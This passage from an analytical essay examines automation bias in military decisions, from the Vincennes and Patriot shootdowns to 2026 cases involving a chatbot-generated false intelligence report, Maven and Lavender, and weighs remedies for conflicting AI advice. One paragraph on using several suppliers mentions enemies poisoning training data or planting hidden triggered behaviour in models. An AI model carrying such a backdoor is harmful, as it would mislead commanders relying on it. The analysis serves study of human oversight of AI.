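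Rogers decided not to fire at 20 nautical miles, as his adviser had asked, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He fired roughly a minute and a half later, at about 10 nautical miles. The wait was reasonable, since new information could still have changed the decision. But his adviser did not use the time to check the altitude, and the new information that reached Rogers was false.

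The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the false altitude report probably had not settled the decision, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, had not answered warnings and had come from an airfield that the military used. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. The system did not record what Rogers and his closest advisers had on their own displays.

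The first public account was also wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe described the aircraft as diving outside its normal air corridor, when it was climbing inside the corridor. Investigators could correct this because they had the tapes, which is a reason for caution about recent incidents without such public data.

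### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, so the soldiers thought their own battery was the target. The Tornado's transponder apparently did not send the reply that would have marked it as friendly.

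Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in the 2003 Iraq war, two of which killed a total of three people. They describe an organisation that had taught its soldiers to trust the system. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default, training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of these incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target.

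The Tornado shootdown is stronger evidence of deference than the Vincennes, because people acted on the machine's error. It is less certain that the soldiers who fired showed automation bias, since they had little time and little on their screens to contradict the classification. The main reason to doubt it was that the coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft was likely to be friendly. Their commanders had much more time to take this into account when they chose the default settings.

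In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance and blamed a series of human and machine failures. It said the system's displays, software and operating philosophy were poorly suited to the mission.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that a special operations analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people.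 Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of their story.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The system reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence. The analyst also had AI rewrite the answer in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence.

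Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. The term may fit the analyst, if the manifest or another source could have exposed the error. It fits the commanders less well, because officials discovered the chatbot's role only just before the planned operation. Commanders who did not know about that role were trusting what looked like a normal report from a human analyst, not deferring to AI.

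Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from. In this case, formatting the report with AI may have made the problem worse, because it hid a sign that readers needed to check the finding.

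The public evidence is thin. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and only one source said the report "almost started a war". Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command gave no immediate comment.

Retellings have already introduced mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the problem, whereas CNN reported that officials discovered it in the analyst's work. None of these accounts mentions a second AI system with a different answer. People prevented the operation by checking the underlying intelligence, but they checked it very late.

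### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Keating reports that more than 150 people died, most of them children, while Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children died. American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System.

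Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be partly right. If an old target list showed a military building where the school stood, the software could have processed the entry correctly and still have contributed to the strike.

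Of the reported causes, outdated intelligence could have led staff to strike the same school even without AI. Over-reliance on AI would mean that someone could have found the error but trusted the system instead. Ignored warnings would be the most relevant to conflicting advice, because staff would have had a correct dissenting source and the strike would still have gone ahead. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the public could not tell how much each cause contributed.

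Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

The number of targets could have made checking difficult. Reviewing 1,000 targets in one day, at one hour each, would take about 42 people working around the clock. Staff may have reviewed many of the targets before the war, but an early review gives a list more time to go out of date. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

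Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. The change is consistent with outdated data being a cause, but Palantir might have made it in any case. The extra review will help only if Maven has newer information to compare with the old entry. Reviewing the same outdated information again could repeat the error and make the target look better supported.

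### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system flags people as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. Keating describes an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972, which relied on unnamed intelligence officers. It reported that military personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

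The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Lauren Kahn's team also doubts the early reports that checks lasted only seconds. No public record shows how long officers spent on each target, what else they looked at or how often they rejected Lavender's suggestions.

Even an accurate count of approvals would not show whether officers had automation bias. If Lavender is right 90 per cent of the time and an officer has no other information, striking has a lower expected harm than not striking only if a wrongful strike is less than nine times as bad as missing a real fighter. A commander who knows the error rate and still approves strikes on family homes may have judged Lavender's accuracy correctly but given too little weight to civilian lives, which more accurate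 beliefs about Lavender would not correct.

If +972's account is right, officers in wartime deferred to AI far more than the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiment. The two groups did different tasks with different systems, so neither result disproves the other.

### Deference, aversion and delay

The cases differ in how people treated the machine's output and in how well the evidence supports each interpretation.

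| Case | Conflicting information | What people did | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NORAD, 1979 and 1980** | Computers showed attacks that the sensors did not | Raised the alert and checked | Useful waiting |
| **Petrov, 1983** | Satellites showed launches that radars had not confirmed | Rejected the warning | Correct override |
| **Vincennes, 1988** | Transponder readings conflicted, and spoken reports contradicted radar data | Fired | Neglect of correct data |
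| **Patriot, 2003** | Little that the crew could see | Fired | Deference, partly due to procedures |
| **Chinese ship, 2026** | The underlying intelligence did not support the report | Prepared to board, then stopped | Possible deference by the analyst |
| **Minab, 2026** | Reported warnings, still unconfirmed | Struck the school | Unclear |
| **Lavender, from 2023** | Not publicly known | Approved strikes | Reported deference, disputed |

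Patriot is the best-supported example of deference to automation. None of the cases clearly shows algorithm aversion, because Petrov was right to reject the warning and the crew of the Vincennes did not distrust Aegis. No case shows a commander stalled by systems that gave conflicting advice.

The circumstances partly explain why nobody stalled. NORAD staff had a procedure for handling a warning that other sensors did not confirm, and Rogers had to decide before the aircraft came too close. Commanders seem more likely to stall when they have neither a procedure nor a clear deadline, as in a long argument over what an enemy intends. The hunt for bin Laden was such a case, though the President still acted.

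In several cases, the person who made the decision never saw the machine's output. Rogers listened to his staff, and the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship had a report in a standard format. Apparent trust in a machine may therefore be trust in a colleague who misread or copied its output.

### Cases that never become public

Published cases overrepresent the failures of commanders who use machine advice, because correct decisions to trust a system are routine and draw far less attention than a wrongful strike that kills people and angers governments. In the month before the Vincennes disaster, American warships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial aircraft. Few people outside the Navy have heard of these encounters, although the crews had to judge the same kinds of radar and transponder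 data as the Vincennes crew.

Delays are even less visible. A commander who waits too long may only miss an opportunity that outsiders may never learn about. If an attack follows, investigators may blame an intelligence failure or poor leadership without recording that two systems disagreed. Omission errors are similarly hard to find, because when a machine gives no alert, investigators have no ignored warning to find.

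Suppose armed forces make five wrongful strikes and stall 20 times. If the public learns of 80 per cent of the strikes and 5 per cent of the stalls, it will hear of four strikes and one stall, even though stalls were four times as common. The real reporting rates are unknown, but with rates like these, a list of seven famous cases could easily contain no stalls.

Outcomes also affect which rejected warnings become famous. Petrov's decision became famous because the warning was false. An officer who dismissed a true warning and avoided serious harm by luck would have good reason to keep quiet. Secrecy also keeps cases from becoming known. The White House memo on the June 1980 alarm was originally classified, and the Chinese ship story became public only because people spoke to reporters.

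These cases can therefore show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. Estimating its frequency would require records of ordinary decisions as well as disasters, including what each system recommended, what the commander knew, how long the decision took and what the commander was waiting for.

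## Procedures, training and display design for machine advice

Several official texts call for armed forces to guard against automation bias, but the published ones contain little guidance for commanders on what to do when AI systems disagree. Officers and researchers have proposed more specific remedies, such as hiding the advice until the user has made a first judgement. Most tests of these remedies used civilians, and none involved a military staff choosing between rival AI systems.

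### What official texts require

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It covers all military AI, including software that only makes predictions or recommendations. It calls on states to train the people who use such systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, but it does not address conflicting advice from different systems.

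United Nations talks in Geneva cover only lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. That definition excludes a tool that only advises a captain. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, the government experts running the talks provisionally agreed that states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The draft also called for understandable interfaces and training, but it named no measures aimed specifically at the bias and did not address conflicting outputs. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, welcomed the clause and asked states to discuss where the risk would arise and how to prevent it.

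The experts' chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the automation-bias clause among the cuts, but its list may be incomplete.

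Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the conference agreed in November only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Binding rules are therefore some way off, and they would cover autonomous weapons, not machine advice.

American policy has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that it does not cover decision-support systems, and want the Pentagon to add rules on human oversight of them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further by treating software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

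On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has met it. The memorandum also orders an AI curriculum for national security staff and faster access to models from several vendors. It does not mention automation bias or set out what staff should do when those vendors' models disagree, but it provides for a classified annex, which could contain more detailed rules.

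### Making a judgement before seeing the advice

On the invented warship, an officer could record an assessment of the unidentified aircraft before the AI systems' figures appear. The officer could then compare this assessment with the figures, and would have a reason to look for the cause of any difference. Investigators could later use the record to see whether the advice changed the officer's mind.

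In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think harder about AI advice, including having them decide before seeing it. The 199 participants were civilians choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing the AI's explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An unpopular safeguard may not last long in a busy headquarters, where staff can find ways around it.

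Officers who decide before seeing the machine's advice may still defer to it when it is wrong. The aircraft test and the experiments with panels of AI advisers both required a first answer, and some people abandoned a correct one when the machine contradicted them. Deciding first also takes time, and officers who have committed themselves to a wrong answer may defend it against good advice. These drawbacks would outweigh the benefits for a staff whose system is much more accurate than its officers.

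Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes a milder version in *The Triage Trap*. The software would show its recommendation immediately but hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a judgement. An analyst could not then approve a target just because the screen showed 97 per cent. But the recommendation would still influence that first judgement, and an analyst with 20 recommendations to check, who would want to start with the least certain, could not tell which those were. Talbert says the influence of such scores is well documented but cites no test of hiding them.

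### Showing accuracy records and data sources

An accuracy record helps an officer decide how much weight to give a system's advice. A list of data sources shows whether two systems are relying on the same report. People in the panel experiments had no way to check this.

A single accuracy figure can mislead, however. Suppose the ship's identification tool was right in 95 per cent of 900 trials in clear conditions and in 60 per cent of 100 trials under jamming. Its overall accuracy is 91.5 per cent, and a captain who saw only that figure would trust the tool far too much under jamming. The display should show the tool's record in the current conditions, but the most dangerous conditions are usually rare, so that record may include few cases.

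CSET recommends that units certify their systems regularly, share performance figures with data scientists, and log software flaws and user mistakes. This would gradually produce better records, but it would take up staff time, and exercise results could go out of date as soon as an enemy changed tactics.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published since 2015 and found that explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI system but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Making more effort to verify advice reduced complacency, so Romeo and Conti favour explanations that prompt users to check for themselves. Their review concerns AI at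 work in general and is only indirect evidence about command, but it is another reason for caution about the Israeli finding that extra data reduced reluctance to approve machine-recommended strikes.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want military systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. This would help investigators, but CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore suggest that the Pentagon require these records to be faithful, meaning they reflect how the system reached its answer. The captain has only a few minutes to decide and would probably get more from the source and time of each underlying report, which the crew can check.

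### Showing the minority view

A combined recommendation can hide a conflicting result from one system, and that system may be the only one with up-to-date information. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the decision.

The experiments with several advisers give limited support for this, because dissent seemed to make people more cautious but not much better at telling which side was right.

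Showing dissent also takes up staff attention. If three systems disagreed as often as the independent warning systems described earlier, a headquarters that assesses 1,000 possible targets in a day would face 270 split verdicts, and spending ten minutes on each would take 45 hours of staff time. The display could show only dissent that comes from a separate source or could move the estimate across the action threshold. But software would then have to decide which disagreements matter, and a bad filter would hide important ones.

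### Tie-breaking rules and time limits

A staff can agree before a crisis which system to follow when systems disagree, so that nobody has to argue about it when time is short. Under the two-sensor rule for missile warnings, officers also know in advance how to interpret a disagreement, but that rule has the advantage of relying on well-understood physics.

Suppose tool A is right 90 per cent of the time and tool B 80 per cent, their errors are independent, and hostile and harmless aircraft are equally common. When the tools disagree, A is right 69 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to follow A. If jamming reduces A's accuracy to 70 per cent and leaves B's unchanged, A is right in only 37 per cent of disagreements, and following B is better. A good rule therefore needs exceptions, and the crew must be able to recognise when they apply.

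Even when A is the better guide, its answer may not justify action. A 69 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile is too low if the captain should fire only above 80 per cent. A more useful rule might name a default action for when the tools disagree, such as holding fire, continuing to track the aircraft and calling it again by radio.

The main drawback of a default is that it is predictable. An enemy who learns that the ship holds fire when its tools give conflicting advice only has to fool one of them. An air-defence unit facing a mass missile attack might choose to fire by default instead, but this could repeat the Patriot shootdowns. Setting the default means deciding which mistake would be worse, and a commander can do this carefully more easily before a possible threat appears.

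A default also needs a set time to take effect. The captain has four minutes, so a three-minute limit would allow a radio call and a reply, and leave a minute to carry out the decision. For slower decisions, the staff could base the limit on when the next useful report is due and when each option will expire.

The evidence that time limits prevent stalls is mixed, and it is indirect because it comes from studies of shoppers. If a limit is too short, officers could wrongly defer to the machine instead of stalling, because they would have no time to check its advice. Talbert accepts that missile defence, where seconds matter, must do without some safeguards, but would keep more of them for planned strikes that raise serious questions of law or escalation.

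### Assigning someone to challenge the advice

Someone assigned to find fault can object without seeming disloyal, and will look for contrary evidence that colleagues have little reason to seek. Heng argues that in decisions to use military force, questioning groupthink and challenging assumptions will matter even more as leaders use more AI advice.

The closest test comes from a doctoral dissertation on military cyber intelligence. Its experiment, with 156 participants, compared a control group with groups that used adversarial questioning, generated alternative scenarios or had aids for reasoning about probability. Adversarial questioning worked best, improving accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and it helped most when the information was ambiguous.

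These results are encouraging but need replication. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 39 people, and small studies often overestimate effects. The reported effect of 1.3 standard deviations is very large for a brief change in how people work. Using a method of questioning also differs from appointing a separate officer with a duty to object, who may have to contradict a superior. And a single accuracy score treats every mistake alike, though a wrongful strike and a missed attack can cause very different amounts of harm.

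A challenger will also object to good advice. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the challenger objects to 7 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 18 of the 90 right ones. Only 28 per cent of the objections are justified. The objections may still be worth hearing because they catch most of the errors, but a commander who finds that nearly three in four are mistaken may start to ignore them.

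Talbert proposes two checks. The person who finds a target with AI would not authorise the attack, and the person who authorises it would first write one sentence explaining why the target meets the criteria at that moment. Separating the roles takes more people and time, and Talbert acknowledges that such checks can become rituals. If officers begin pasting in the software's explanation, the sentence no longer shows that anyone has thought about the target.

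### Using several suppliers

The White House memorandum criticises dependence on single vendors and calls for quick access to the most advanced models. The risk of shared errors is another reason to use several suppliers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could corrupt a model's training data or plant hidden behaviour that begins only under certain conditions. Every tool built on that model might then fail at once, while a tool from another supplier might keep working.

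The disadvantage is more conflict. Suppose two tools answer the same yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases and each is wrong in 100. If both are wrong in 42 cases, they disagree in 116. If both are wrong in only 33, they disagree in 134. Each shared error that is removed adds two conflicts, because the tools still make the same number of errors but in different cases. The figures of 42 and 33 correspond to the error correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family (0.36) and from different families (0.26).

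Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how well the commander handles disagreement.

| How the commander handles conflicts | Errors with similar tools | Errors with more varied tools |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a side at random | 100 | 100 |
| Picks the right side 70% of the time | 77 | 73 |

A commander who picks between the tools at random gains nothing from a second tool, however varied the two are, since one tool alone would also make 100 errors, but a commander who can often tell which tool is right gains from both the second tool and the variety. Variety also helps when holding fire is a safe response to disagreement, because only a shared false alarm would then lead to a wrongful shot. But more varied tools would also disagree about more real attackers, so a commander who holds fire whenever the tools disagree would miss more of them.

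Using several suppliers therefore makes the other remedies more valuable, especially displays of data sources and rules for handling conflicting advice. It also costs money, takes training time, and may add little variety, because models from different companies still make many of the same errors. Before buying another system, a procurement office should test how often it and the existing one fail on the same cases, using cases that resemble the command's own work.

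### When software has already narrowed the options

Most of these remedies help a commander judge what is on the screen. Talbert argues that a more serious problem can arise earlier, when software ranks or filters the possibilities and shows only the top one. Talbert calls this the triage trap. Even a sceptical commander cannot choose alternatives that never appear, whereas commanders affected by automation bias see the alternatives but give them too little weight.

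Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras for a role-player, who left through a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise. The system gave that camera feed a low priority and promoted others with more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that someone had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. Talbert acknowledges that this is one anecdote, but it shows how a second source can expose an omission that nobody looking at the ranked results would notice.

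An organisation can make automation bias worse. Talbert notes that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. Officers who have learned to question AI may still approve targets quickly if their superiors reward speed and treat hesitation as failure. On this view, training individuals achieves little unless commanders also change the software, the standing orders and how they assess their staff.

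Kahn (2025) is more optimistic in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Kahn agrees that putting a person in front of a machine does not make it safe, but argues that armed forces have unusual control over their users through training, testing and doctrine. Armed forces can also teach people when to leave a machine alone. The US Navy, for example, tells F/A-18 pilots to monitor a catapult launch closely but keep their hands off the stick, because the computer is more reliable at that moment.

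The low rate of commission errors among West Point cadets is consistent with Kahn's view, though the study could not show that training was the cause. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations on the systems they use. The examinations could include deliberately wrong recommendations, which would give armed forces better evidence of whether training works.

The two arguments are compatible. Suppose software lists the best option in 90 per cent of cases and officers choose it 70 per cent of the time when they see it, so that they choose the best option in 63 per cent of all cases. Training that raised the 70 per cent to 90 would raise the total to 81 per cent, while a perfect filter, which always lists the best option, would raise it only to 70 per cent without training. But if the software lists the best option in only half of cases, the same training would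 raise the total from 35 per cent to 45, and a perfect filter would raise it to 70.

A headquarters can find out which situation it is in by having analysts assess a random sample of the options its software discarded, using the original data. This takes analysts away from current work, but reviewing only approved targets would never reveal what the filter had missed.

Training helps only if officers have enough time to use it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want someone to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. A command that strikes 1,000 targets a day, as American forces did at the start of the war with Iran, would need a large team of reviewers for every stage or would have to strike fewer targets.
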